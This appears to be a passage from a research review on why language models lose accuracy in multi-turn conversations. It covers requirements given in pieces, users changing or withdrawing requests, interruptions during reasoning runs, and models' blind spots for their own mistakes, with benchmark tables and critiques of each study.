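All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, some much newer, on 414 tasks from the same collection. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of four of the newer models solved, first with the whole task in one message and then with it spread over several turns.

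| Model | Maths | Code | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 → 77 | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 → 73 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 56 | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |

Across all eight models, the average fell from 92% to 55%. This relative loss of 40% is almost the same as in the original study, but that doesn't rule out improvement. Chen and colleagues score only the final answer, whereas Laban and colleagues count the best one, which can only raise the score. Also, none of the four models in the table was its developer's most capable.

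These models have nearly solved the problem in code. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on programming conversations may be the reason. The database scores are harder to interpret because five of the eight models, ranging from open models with under 30 billion weights to Claude Sonnet 5, solved 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks. The test itself may be limiting the scores of such different models, perhaps because some conversations leave the required form of the answer unclear.

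### Whether the model misunderstands the user

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that these failures come from a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer, rather than a lack of capability. They consider guessing reasonable because training rewards helpful replies and discourages evasive ones. When a user leaves something out, the model fills it in with what an average user would want. If the user then adds a detail without commenting on the model's answer, the model may take that silence as approval.

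They split a model's chance of giving the right response $R$ in a conversation $C$ into two parts, summed over everything the user might want, $I$:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

The first factor is the chance that the model solves the task once it has interpreted the user's intent correctly. The second is the probability it gives to that correct interpretation. A model that solves 95% of the tasks it interprets correctly, but interprets the user correctly in only 60% of conversations, succeeds in 57% of them, assuming it never succeeds after a misinterpretation. Liu and colleagues claim that larger models or better training alone can't raise the second factor, because the information the model needs isn't in the conversation.

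Their remedy is a second model, the Mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant then answers only that request. The Mediator follows a few rules that another model derived from pairs of failed conversations and full instructions that succeeded. The table shows average scores on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. Liu and colleagues used the original shards but put them in a logical order.

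| Model | Full instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(For GPT-5.2's full-instruction average, the paper gives 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The Mediator recovered around 60% of the loss for each model. A memory system that stores and retrieves facts about the user raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, and a summary raised it to 54.7, so the model doesn't seem to have simply forgotten what the user said.

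The controls support only part of this explanation. The model lacks information when it guesses early in the conversation, but by the end the user has stated every requirement. Models do nearly as well when they read those same requirements in one message as when they read the original instruction, so a lack of information can't explain why they still fail on the last turn.

The final message that restates everything is a better test because it makes the user's wish fully explicit while leaving the earlier conversation in the context. If the mismatch were the whole problem, scores should return to the level reached when all shards arrive in one message. They stayed 18 points below it for GPT-4o-mini and 14 points below it for GPT-4o, even though the models got an extra attempt and were told that their earlier solutions were wrong. The earlier conversation must have done some harm of its own.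 Liu and colleagues could reply that it leads the model to misread even a clear message, but "mismatch" would then cover any failure to follow a clear request, and their account would hardly differ from that of Laban and colleagues, who also think the models can solve the tasks.

The Mediator both states the user's wish clearly and keeps the assistant from reading its own earlier answers, so its success doesn't settle the question. One of its rules is to use only what the user said. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.9 with the Mediator. In the original study, it scored 84.4 when given a single message that listed the user's requirements without interpretation. The setups differ somewhat, but the comparison makes it doubtful that the Mediator's interpretation of the user was what helped.

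Liu and colleagues also point out that strong and weak models lose a similar share of their score, which they give as about 60%. That figure appears to be the share the models kept, which ranged from 50% to 66%. The losses were therefore fairly similar, but models trained in similar ways could also share a weakness in handling conversations.

Newer results contradict the claim that training can't close the gap. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost nothing in code, although it had no more information about the user than older models. Chen and colleagues trained four smaller models to predict the same tokens after a conversation as their original versions predict when given the complete request. This raised their accuracy by 10.8 points on average, without any information about a particular user's habits.

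They also found that accuracy fell by a further 4.4 points when the user sent two extra messages that clarified a requirement without changing it. Clarification should reduce a mismatch, so this also suggests that the conversation itself can lower accuracy. Most likely, a wrong guess about what the user wants often starts the failure, and the text the model then builds on that guess helps to keep it going.

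### Finding the step that went wrong

Starting a new conversation removes the wrong guess but may also remove things the model got right. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a program that estimates which earlier step was wrong so that the assistant can repair only that step.

Loci needs a list of everything the user might want and a record of the requirements the assistant took from each exchange. Suppose the user wrote that she can't leave before noon, but the assistant recorded that she must leave before noon. It also recorded, correctly, that she wants a direct train. The assistant offers the only train that fits both recorded requirements, and she declines. Her refusal shows that something is wrong, but not which requirement the assistant misread.

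Loci considers each remaining train in turn and calculates how well it would explain the record if it were the one she wanted. Assume that the assistant records a requirement correctly 90% of the time and that all trains are equally likely at first. In a simple version of the calculation, a train gets a factor of 0.9 for each recorded requirement it meets and 0.1 for each one it breaks:

| Remaining train | Before noon | Direct | Weight | Probability |
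|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | yes | no | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 32% |
| 13:00 | no | yes | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 32% |
| 15:00 | no | yes | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 32% |
| 17:00 | no | no | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 4% |

The probability that a requirement is wrong is the total probability of the trains that break it. With $b(x)$ for the probability of train $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ equal to 1 if the train meets requirement $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, this is

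$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,\bigl(1 - \ell_i(x)\bigr)$$

"Before noon" scores 32 + 32 + 4 = 68% and "direct" scores 32 + 4 = 36%. The scores can add up to more than 100% because both requirements may be wrong. Loci then takes the requirement with the highest score. It deletes the requirement if the score is above an upper threshold, keeps it if the score is below a lower one, and otherwise asks the user about it. At 68%, Loci might well ask her whether she really has to leave before noon.

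Morosini and colleagues tested this in games of Twenty Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B playing both the assistant and the user. The assistant can misread an answer, for example by ruling out an animal for which the user would have said yes. After a first wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8 more steps (questions, checks or wrong guesses) to reach the right answer. Checking the most recent requirements first, which was the best simple method on average, took 20 steps, and starting over took 42. Across four subjects, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer steps than the best alternative in each. When Llama chose which requirements to check, it did much worse than Loci, perhaps because whatever made it misread an answer also kept it from finding the mistake.

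The advantage was smaller in conversations about bookings, such as finding a cheap hotel in the east of a city. Loci needed 2.6 extra steps, compared with 3.2 for starting over. Opening a new conversation is therefore quite good advice when the user has only a few requirements to repeat, but it adds many steps after twenty questions.

Loci's success shows that correcting a few steps and keeping the rest can often rescue a failed conversation. It also suggests that a separate program should look for the mistake, at least when the assistant is a small model. It is weaker evidence about why ordinary chat models hold on to their guesses, because these tests are designed so that a candidate the assistant has ruled out stays ruled out until a repair. A chat model has no such fixed list and could in principle recover at any turn.

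Loci also needs a complete list of what a user might want, which exists for trains but not for most essays or programs. It starts only after a clear sign of failure, such as a rejected offer, and it was tested with simulated users who answered its checks reliably. It also assumes that the user wants the same thing throughout. If a user turns down the morning train because her meeting has moved to the afternoon, Loci would look for a misreading even though the assistant recorded her original request correctly.

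## Requests that the user changes along the way

A user might turn down the morning train because her meeting has moved. The model read her original request correctly, but the request has changed, and the model has to work out how much of the earlier conversation still applies. Such changes seem to be common. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) compared what programmers said they wanted from a chat model with what they then asked it. In the control group, 38% of conversations kept to the stated aim throughout, and most shifts came right after the first answer.

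*Exploring Conversational Adaptability* (Chen and Huang, 2025), an early test of how models handle changed requests, found that four models often failed to follow the latest version of a request, and that GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3.5. Developers have long since replaced those models. Newer experiments test different kinds of change separately, and the results differ a lot between them.

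### Four kinds of change

Suppose the user asks what her trip to Edinburgh will cost. The return ticket is £80, the hotel is £60 a night and she wants to stay two nights, so the answer is 80 + 2 × 60 = £200. Each row of the table continues from there.

| What she writes next | Kind of change | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Breakfast is another £10 a night." | Adds a detail | 80 + 2 × 70 = £220 |
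| "Make it three nights." | Replaces a detail | 80 + 3 × 60 = £260 |
| "How many nights could I afford with £300?" | Switches to a related task | (300 − 80) / 60 ≈ 3.7, so three nights |
| "What about three nights?" and then "No, forget that." | Proposes a change and rejects it | Still £200 |

When a user adds a detail, everything she said before still applies, as when she reveals a request in parts. When she replaces a detail, the old number no longer applies, but the others do. It is more complicated when she switches to a different question. The fare and the room price still apply, but the model now has to find the number of nights, and the earlier total is irrelevant. If a change she proposes is rejected, the model should answer as if she had never proposed it, although its context now contains both "two nights" and "three nights".

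### Conversations that end at a known task

Grading a model on a changing request is hard because someone has to know the right answer at the end. Tack and colleagues therefore start with existing test problems whose answers are known. The original problem becomes what the user wants in her last message, and a model writes the earlier messages. For a replacement, it makes up a wrong value that the user gives first and corrects later, and for a switch, it makes up an earlier question that shares some of the details. In the Edinburgh conversation, the user might first ask how many nights £300 will buy at a fare of £90, then correct the fare to £80, and finally ask for the cost of two nights. The final answer should still be £200.

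They tested nine models. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 solved, with each kind of change occurring twice per conversation.

| | School maths | Database queries | Web research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Details added | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Details replaced | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
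| Replaced and switched | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
| All three (six changes) | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

After six changes to the request, GPT-5.5's maths score fell from 99.0% to 80.5%, and the other eight models ended between 73.5% and 83%. The length of the conversation alone doesn't explain the drop. GPT-5.1 scored 87.0% in four-message conversations with three changes, and 87.5% when three repetitions by the user extended these to seven messages. It scored 82% when the seven messages contained six changes.

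Replacing details of a request partway through had little effect on GPT-5.5's results. Out of 200 maths problems, it got four more wrong after two replacements than when it received the whole task in one message. It also solved three fewer database tasks out of 100, but two more coding tasks out of 50. Differences this small could easily be chance. When the user switched tasks twice in maths, the model got 23 more problems wrong, which is unlikely to be chance.

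The harm also depends on the kind of work. In web research, added details did by far the most damage, and switching did hardly any. The coding results are too coarse to rank the kinds of change, because there were only 50 tasks and each one is worth two percentage points.

Tack and colleagues suggest that switching is harder because the model has to disregard more of what came before. In maths, models did better when the conversation ended right after a switch than when the user added or replaced details afterwards. The models seem to have trouble combining details from before the switch with later ones.

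However, the test makes replacements easy to spot. The messages often begin with a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that", and many of the changes in maths correct a slip, which makes them more like the news about Leeds than a change in what the user wants. A user who mentions her new plan in passing might get worse results. Accuracy also fell gradually as the number of replacements grew, so the 97% figure for two replacements does not apply to ten.

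### Coding scores of zero

On the coding tasks, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell from 72%, 84% and 56% to 0% after the user changed the request six times. These scores may partly reflect a limit on tool calls rather than an inability to fix programs after a change. Each agent could make only 100 tool calls per user message, and Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT-5.1, used them all. Fewer than four calls in 100 ran or edited code, and the rest searched or read files.

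An agent that runs out of calls gets no credit, even if it understood the request. GPT-5.1 solved 62% of the coding tasks when the user only replaced details, but none in any version with a switch. It did fail to complete the work, but this may have more to do with how it explores a growing project than with how it interprets the request. DeepSeek's unchanged score of 76% isn't comparable with GPT-5.1's zero, because DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 were given a higher limit of 200 calls after hitting the limit more readily.

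### Knowing the current request and acting on it

A model can fail after a change because it has lost track of what the user wants, or because it knows and still produces something else. To test the first possibility, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 after every message in the maths conversations to state the user's current request, and had another model judge the answers. GPT-5.1 was right 96% of the time with two replacements and 82% with two switches. It therefore nearly always knew about a replaced detail, but often didn't know what the user was asking for after a switch. (It solved 87% of the problems with two switches, so it must sometimes have solved a problem it had described wrongly, or the judge was too strict.)

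A model doesn't need to keep track of what the user wants if each message restates it. In one experiment, every message after the first included a full restatement. For example, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count" was followed by a restatement that the goal was the number of customers who were female, born before 1950 and from the district of Sokolov. These restatements raised GPT-5.5's score on conversations with switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the whole request came in a single message. Losing track of the request seems to account for about two thirds of the loss. The remaining five points are only five questions, but scores with restatements also stayed below 80% for every other combination of changes. Asking the model to list the relevant conditions itself helped less.

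The gap between identifying the current rules and following them is much clearer in smaller models. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conversations in which the user sets rules for the form of the replies, such as capital letters or a word limit, and later changes or withdraws some of them. They trained the model to list the current and withdrawn rules and to write replies that obey the current ones. After training, it listed the rules perfectly in 92% of turns. But its replies followed about 26% of the withdrawn rules, up from 11% before training, apparently because practice in obeying rules made it obey old ones too.

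Varshney and Yadav then showed the model pairs of replies and trained it to prefer the one that did not follow a withdrawn rule. The rate at which it followed withdrawn rules fell to 4%, while the lists stayed about as accurate as before. So the model already had the knowledge, and penalizing it for ignoring that knowledge helped. However, the trained model handled 66% of prompts correctly on a general test of following instructions, down from 72.5% for the original model.

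They also found that reminding a model which rules have been withdrawn can make it more likely to follow them. When they gave the untrained model a correct list of current rules, it followed 8% of the withdrawn ones. When the list also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, it followed 33%. A user who restates her request to a small model should probably leave out what no longer applies.

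In *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026), the user requests extra functions in a program and then withdraws one of the requests. Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function in 1% of cases after two requests and in 40% after eight. Occasionally it did so next to a comment saying that it had removed the function. The model wrote its program only at the end of the conversation, so it had no earlier code to copy, and the old request in the context was enough to cause the error.

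Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never made this mistake in about 600 cases each. This is good evidence that larger models can ignore a plainly withdrawn requirement, at least in short programs. In a separate comparison, a one-sentence note about the withdrawal lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of this mistake from 13.5% to 8.7%, so mentioning what no longer applies doesn't always do harm.

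### Many changes in one conversation

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses than Tack and colleagues did. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, turns tasks with known answers into conversations in which the user adds, deletes and replaces requirements. The user adds some requirements only to withdraw them later, and the researchers included these in the benchmark only if obeying them would change the grade. At the end, the user asks for the final answer without repeating what she wants.

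All eight models did worse in these conversations than when they got the final request in a single message. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 59% of the tasks when given a single message, 34% in the easiest conversations and 18% in the hardest. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 63% to 26%. The single-message scores look low because only complete success counts, and Gemini never fully succeeded on the summary and table-description tasks, which make up 42 of the 125. That means its score on the other 83 tasks fell from 95% to 40%.

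The hardest conversations in a larger trial run lasted 37 turns on average, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether length caused the low scores. They gave Qwen3.5-122B the complete final request in the first message, then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed. The average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message. When the request changed during conversations of the same length, the average was 0.469.

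This rules out length as the main cause, but it doesn't show that changes account for the whole difference of 0.265. The control also has every requirement in one place, whereas the changing conversations spread them over many turns, which alone makes models perform much worse. School maths was an exception, with the control and the changing conversations both scoring 0.667, compared with 0.952 for a single message. Zhang and colleagues put this down to the model committing to an answer too early. The result comes from only 21 problems, so it may not replicate, and it conflicts with Tack and colleagues' test, in which repetitions were harmless.

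Their remedy, StateForge, uses a second model to keep a list of what the user currently wants. After each message, this model removes requirements that she has dropped or replaced, along with any conclusions that depended on them. If she extends her stay to three nights, the model should remove both "two nights" and the total of £200. StateForge puts the list just before her latest message and leaves the rest of the conversation in the context. A final check compares the answer with the required format. The scores are again for Qwen3.5-122B, but from a different run than the length test.

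| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Changing conversation | 0.367 |
| With a running summary of the history | 0.354 |
| With another program that shortens the history | 0.392 |
| With StateForge | 0.467 |
| With a perfectly accurate list of current requirements | 0.549 |
| Final request in a single message | 0.778 |

StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss. A perfect list of what the user wanted recovered 44%, so more than half of the loss remained even with that list in the context. The old conversation was also still in the context, and it seems to have interfered with the work, as it did when GPT-5.5 got a full restatement.

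StateForge's careful bookkeeping probably wasn't what helped. In a repeat of the experiment, it scored 0.428, while a plain recap with the same number of model calls and the same token budget scored 0.441. That difference could easily be due to chance, so a user or a product could probably get much of the benefit by asking for a recap. In a test with live tools, restating the final request at the end eliminated the loss, although that test, too, used only Qwen3.5-122B.

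### Accepted and rejected changes

Chen and colleagues insert different messages into the same conversation, so they can separate changing a request from revealing it in parts. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. After mentioning the four bags, the user either continues with the other details, asks two questions about the number of bags without proposing a change, or proposes two bags instead. If she proposes two bags, she then either accepts the change, which makes the answer $150, or rejects it, which leaves the answer at $300.

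| Condition | Average accuracy, eight models |
|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Same, with two questions about one detail | 51.0% |
| Same, with a change that the user accepts | 49.9% |
| Same, with a change that the user rejects | 47.4% |

Compared with the same conversation without a change, an accepted change lowered scores by 5.55 points. A rejected change lowered them by 8.06, even though it leaves the task as it was. Most of the loss from an accepted change also appeared when the user only asked two questions, so the change itself accounts for about one point. Rejection still lowered scores by 7.5 points when the researchers put the whole exchange into a single message, so the problem doesn't require a long conversation.

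The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 253 of the 414 tasks without a change, 257 with an accepted change, 241 with a rejected one, and 224 after the two harmless questions, its lowest result. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on the code tasks fell from 99% to 44% when the user accepted a change. In these tasks, the change is always a new name for a function, and a program that defines both names counts as wrong, so Gemini may well have written working programs with the wrong function name.

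Chen and colleagues looked at problems that were answered correctly without the change but incorrectly with it. The rejected content appeared in 60% of the wrong answers after a rejection, and the old content appeared in 31% after an acceptance. In one problem, GPT-5.6 Luna had to calculate how much more Jairus earns than Jenny if he gets $0.80 per task, she gets $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested raising Jairus's rate to $0.90 and then rejected the idea, but the model still used $0.90 and answered $8 instead of $6. The percentages probably overstate how often this caused the error, because the automatic check also counts answers that only mention the old or rejected value in an explanation.

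Repeated proposals lowered accuracy further. Averaged over four models, accuracy was 20.8 points lower after four different proposals that the user rejected, compared with 8.1 points lower after the same number of messages with questions.

Chen and colleagues' training method, Intent-OPSD, teaches a model to answer a conversation the way its original version answers the complete request. That request contains the new detail if the user accepted the change and the old detail if she rejected it. Chen and colleagues compared Intent-OPSD with ordinary fine-tuning on the original version's correct answers. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for four open models with 7 to 26 billion weights.

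| Conversation | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| Questions only | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| Change accepted | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| Change rejected | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |

The overall gain of 10.81 points is large, but most of it isn't specific to changed requests. The models improved most in conversations where nothing changed. Before training, they scored 14.6 points lower after a rejected proposal than in conversations without a change, and after training, the gap was 20.9 points. For rejected proposals, Intent-OPSD was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues did not try pairs of replies like Varshney and Yadav's, which directly penalise the use of withdrawn content.

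## New information and errors in the middle of a reasoning run

In all of those conversations, the user waited for the model to finish before changing anything. But a reasoning run can take minutes, and a user who sees her agent searching for trains from London when she is leaving from Leeds will want to correct it straight away.

### Stopping, inserting and resuming

A standard chat model can't respond to a message the user sends while it is writing, because that message isn't in its context yet. The program around the model normally holds the message until the reply is finished. To deliver it sooner, the program has to stop the model, insert the message into the text so far and let the model continue from there.

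Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested how well models continue. One of their problems, slightly simplified, asks how long it takes 40 students to try an escape room if six can enter at a time and each group gets 45 minutes. Suppose the user corrects the group size to eight while the model is working:

1. The model writes in its reasoning run that 40 students make seven groups of up to six.
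2. The program stops the model before it multiplies 7 by 45.
3. The program inserts the update that eight students can enter at a time, not six.
4. The model continues from the problem, its unfinished reasoning and the update.

The model should keep the 40 students and the 45 minutes, replace the seven groups with five, and answer 225 minutes. If it continues with seven groups, it will answer 315.

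The researchers first let each model solve a problem without interruption, so that they could then cut off the reasoning run at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its full length. They used 500 school maths problems from GSM8K, 500 harder ones from MATH-500, the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The main results are for three open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion weights: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

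### Demands for a quick answer

Some of the interruptions added no new facts and only told the model to answer. In the strictest version, the program ended the reasoning run, so the model had to answer with whatever it had worked out. Answers were generally better when the interruption came later, which suggests that the reasoning was useful throughout. On hard problems, though, the models often kept reasoning in the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they wrote the reasoning as comments in the code. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage.

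The small Qwen3-1.7B sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In one problem, Chris is 4, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Caroline is three times older than Ben. When the model was forced to give Caroline's age at once, it answered 12. It then worked through the problem step by step and got the correct answer, 24.

In a milder version, the model could keep reasoning but received a message that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible. Accuracy hardly changed on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on hard ones. Most of the loss came from what the researchers call panic, in which a model ends its reasoning almost immediately. GPT-OSS-20B did this in 30.5% of AIME runs when the request came 30% of the way through, and in 4.6% when it came at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B ended its reasoning this way more often.

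The user asked the model to stop quickly, so doing so is a fault only if it leads to a wrong answer. This clearly happened in one run, where GPT-OSS had to calculate the chance that a lottery player who had won a prize had won the grand prize. It had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and only one of these wins the grand prize, so the answer is 1/115. After the request to hurry, it wrote out the same counts correctly but then gave 1/105.

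### Updates to the task

To create each update, GPT-5 altered a problem so that its answer changed, then wrote a message restoring the original, so the right final answer was known in advance. The researchers checked every problem by hand. In maths, an update usually restored several details at once, which is harder than correcting one number. When the models got the altered problems without an update, they almost never gave the original answers, so they weren't simply reciting answers from their training data.

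Later updates generally did more harm, and in the worst case a late update cut accuracy by 60%. A model that is 90% of the way through its reasoning has more results that depend on the old numbers, and it may already have settled on an answer.

According to Wu and colleagues, about 80% of the errors after an update at the 30% mark came from self-doubt, where the model questioned the update and kept solving the original problem. In one programming task, the update changed the lowest possible score from 0 to 1. The model quoted the update, noted that it contradicted the original problem, and went back and forth between the two. GPT-5 identified these cases and agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 50. Self-doubt was most common in maths, and GPT-OSS showed very little of it.

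The models may have had some reason to doubt the updates, because the researchers inserted them into the reasoning run, where the model normally writes all the text. The researchers did state in the system prompt that the user might send updates there, but the models had probably never seen this in training. Two results suggest that the placement mattered. When the researchers added a few sentences in the model's own voice confirming that the update came from the user, the losses disappeared on GSM8K and MATH-500 and shrank on the harder problems. Closing the reasoning run and sending the update as an ordinary user message also worked better than the bare insertion. So the 60% figure probably reflects confusion about who wrote the update as well as difficulty in changing course. The losses that remained on hard problems after the confirmation are better evidence of that difficulty.

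With the confirmation, the models usually finished in fewer tokens than a restart would have taken. On a hard problem, a user who cares more about the answer than about saving tokens may still do better to restart with the corrected version, at least with models like these.

All the reasoning models in the study date from 2025. Developers of proprietary models don't let outsiders edit their models' reasoning, so the researchers could only imitate the test on a newer one, GPT-5.4-Mini. They switched off its internal reasoning and had it write its thoughts into the visible answer. The same three failures appeared, but the researchers warn that this doesn't measure how the model normally reasons. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on reasoning models from 2026, so the size of the effect in current flagship models is unknown.

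### A new question during a search

Users can also interrupt an agent while it is looking something up. Suppose an agent is finding out which basketball team Louis Dunbar played for, and the user then asks how many countries that team has played in. The agent still needs the team's name, the Harlem Globetrotters, but has to answer a different question. *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that search agents trained only on fixed questions often retrieved the right evidence for the new question and then answered the old one.

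They tested this on four collections of questions that require several linked facts. Qwen2.5-3B, after ordinary search training, averaged 34% when it received each question whole and 11% when the question arrived as a series of interruptions. The newer Qwen3-4B dropped much less, from 41% to 37%.

The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, interrupting their searches at varying points. This raised the scores on interrupted questions to 31% and 45% without lowering scores on ordinary ones. Qwen3-4B now did slightly better with interruptions than without them (42%), probably because they divide a hard question into easier steps. They would have given the same help before training, so the original drop from 41% to 37% may understate the trouble they caused. During training, the program deleted any answer the model gave before the last question arrived, so the model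 couldn't build on it.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted larger agents partway through tasks on websites, such as shopping or managing a code project. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of 165 tasks when the user added a requirement. The researchers compared this only with runs in which the agent never heard about the requirement, so we can't tell how many failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the tasks.

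### Mistakes in the model's own text

A user's correction gives the model something to react to, but the model has to find mistakes in its own reasoning without that help. It may miss a mistake because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by changing only who appeared to have made the mistake. If a user's message contained the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, the model corrected it. If the same claim appeared in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply there. Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

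$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{mistake in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{mistake in the user's message})}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when a mistake is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. A drop from 80% to 28%, for example, is a blind spot of 65%. Fourteen open models without reasoning runs had an average blind spot of 64.5% on problems ranging from simple sums to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

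Most of these mistakes were planted, and planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Most of a model's uncorrected mistakes therefore seem to survive for some reason other than being in its own text. Often the model probably can't recognise them in anyone's text.

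The position of the mistake may matter too, because a model is expected to respond to a user's message but is likely to end its own reply once it has stated an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where the turn ends.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the example replies used in ordinary fine-tuning, which contain almost no corrections. In most of the collections examined, the median example had no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two collections of reasoning runs the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced the blind spot by 76%. This supports the explanation but does not show that the lack of such examples was the whole cause.

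### What reinforcement learning changed

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models couldn't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. At the time, researchers usually had a model finish an answer before asking it to look for mistakes. Reinforcement learning has since produced models that check their work and backtrack within a single reasoning run. When Tsui planted a mistake in the text of several such models, the most common first word of their continuations was one that introduces a correction. The 2023 finding no longer describes reasoning models well, but they may not recover from every bad start.

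In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted unhelpful text at the start of reasoning runs and let the models continue, to test whether they would recover. For a problem about a polynomial, the text might be empty filler, a discussion of photosynthesis, a solution for a slightly different polynomial, or a wrong solution to the right problem. They tested five models on problems in mathematics, science and programming. The models had 7 to 70 billion weights and had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

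When the researchers asked whether a passage dealt with the right question, the larger models recognised irrelevant text almost perfectly. When the researchers inserted the same text into the models' own reasoning, the models often continued it. Every kind of insertion lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92%. When only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage was inserted, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other model families, including one trained with reinforcement learning, showed a similar pattern, so imitation alone doesn't explain it.

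A model working on a polynomial rarely switches to photosynthesis, so these drops don't show how often reasoning runs go wrong in practice. The wrong solutions are more realistic because another reasoning model wrote them. They were also the hardest for the models to identify, which makes a failure to recover less surprising.

### Whether "wait" marks a change of course

Reasoning runs are full of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check that", and a user who can read them may take them as signs that the model has caught a mistake. Yang and colleagues read 30 runs in which the 70-billion-weight model had failed to recover from a short irrelevant passage. In 29 of them, the model had stopped at least once to reconsider, but it had checked a detail within the irrelevant problem rather than whether it was solving the right problem.

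In this test, such a phrase is almost worthless as evidence of recovery. Even if every successful run contained one, the likelihood ratio would be

$$\frac{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{recovered})}{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{failed})} \le \frac{1}{29/30} \approx 1.03$$

A reader who gave the model a 50% chance of recovering should raise that to 51% at most after seeing a phrase like "Wait, no". The text after the phrase is more informative. In 16 of 30 successful runs, the model wrote that its reasoning wasn't about the question it had been given, and then returned to that question. The phrase can also lead a model away from the right answer, as when Wu and colleagues' models wrote "Wait, no" and then doubted a correct update.

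Adding such a phrase can still help. When Tsui added "Wait" after a planted mistake, the blind spot of the 14 models without reasoning runs shrank by 89.3%. These models rarely write "Wait" on their own, but after it they are likely to continue with a correction where they would otherwise have ended the reply. However, Tsui added it only after wrong answers. Adding it after correct answers might make some models give them up, as "Are you sure?" did.

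The effect was smaller in reasoning models. Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" to the inserted text. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points after wrong solutions and after complete solutions to a slightly different problem, but it still reached at most about half its normal level. After the other insertions, it rose by 2 to 13 points. A general instruction to find and correct mistakes made almost no difference.

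### Systems that listen while they generate

Some newer voice systems are full-duplex, meaning they can take in speech while producing it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* describes one that alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output. The user can interrupt it at any point because new input keeps entering its context. If a question needs longer reasoning, it passes the whole conversation to a second model in the background and keeps talking to the user while it waits for results.

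OpenAI uses a similar division of labour in GPT-Live, a voice model released in July 2026. Its previous voice mode treated silence as the end of a turn, so it could mistake a short pause for the user having finished. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the new model listens and speaks at the same time and delegates harder work.

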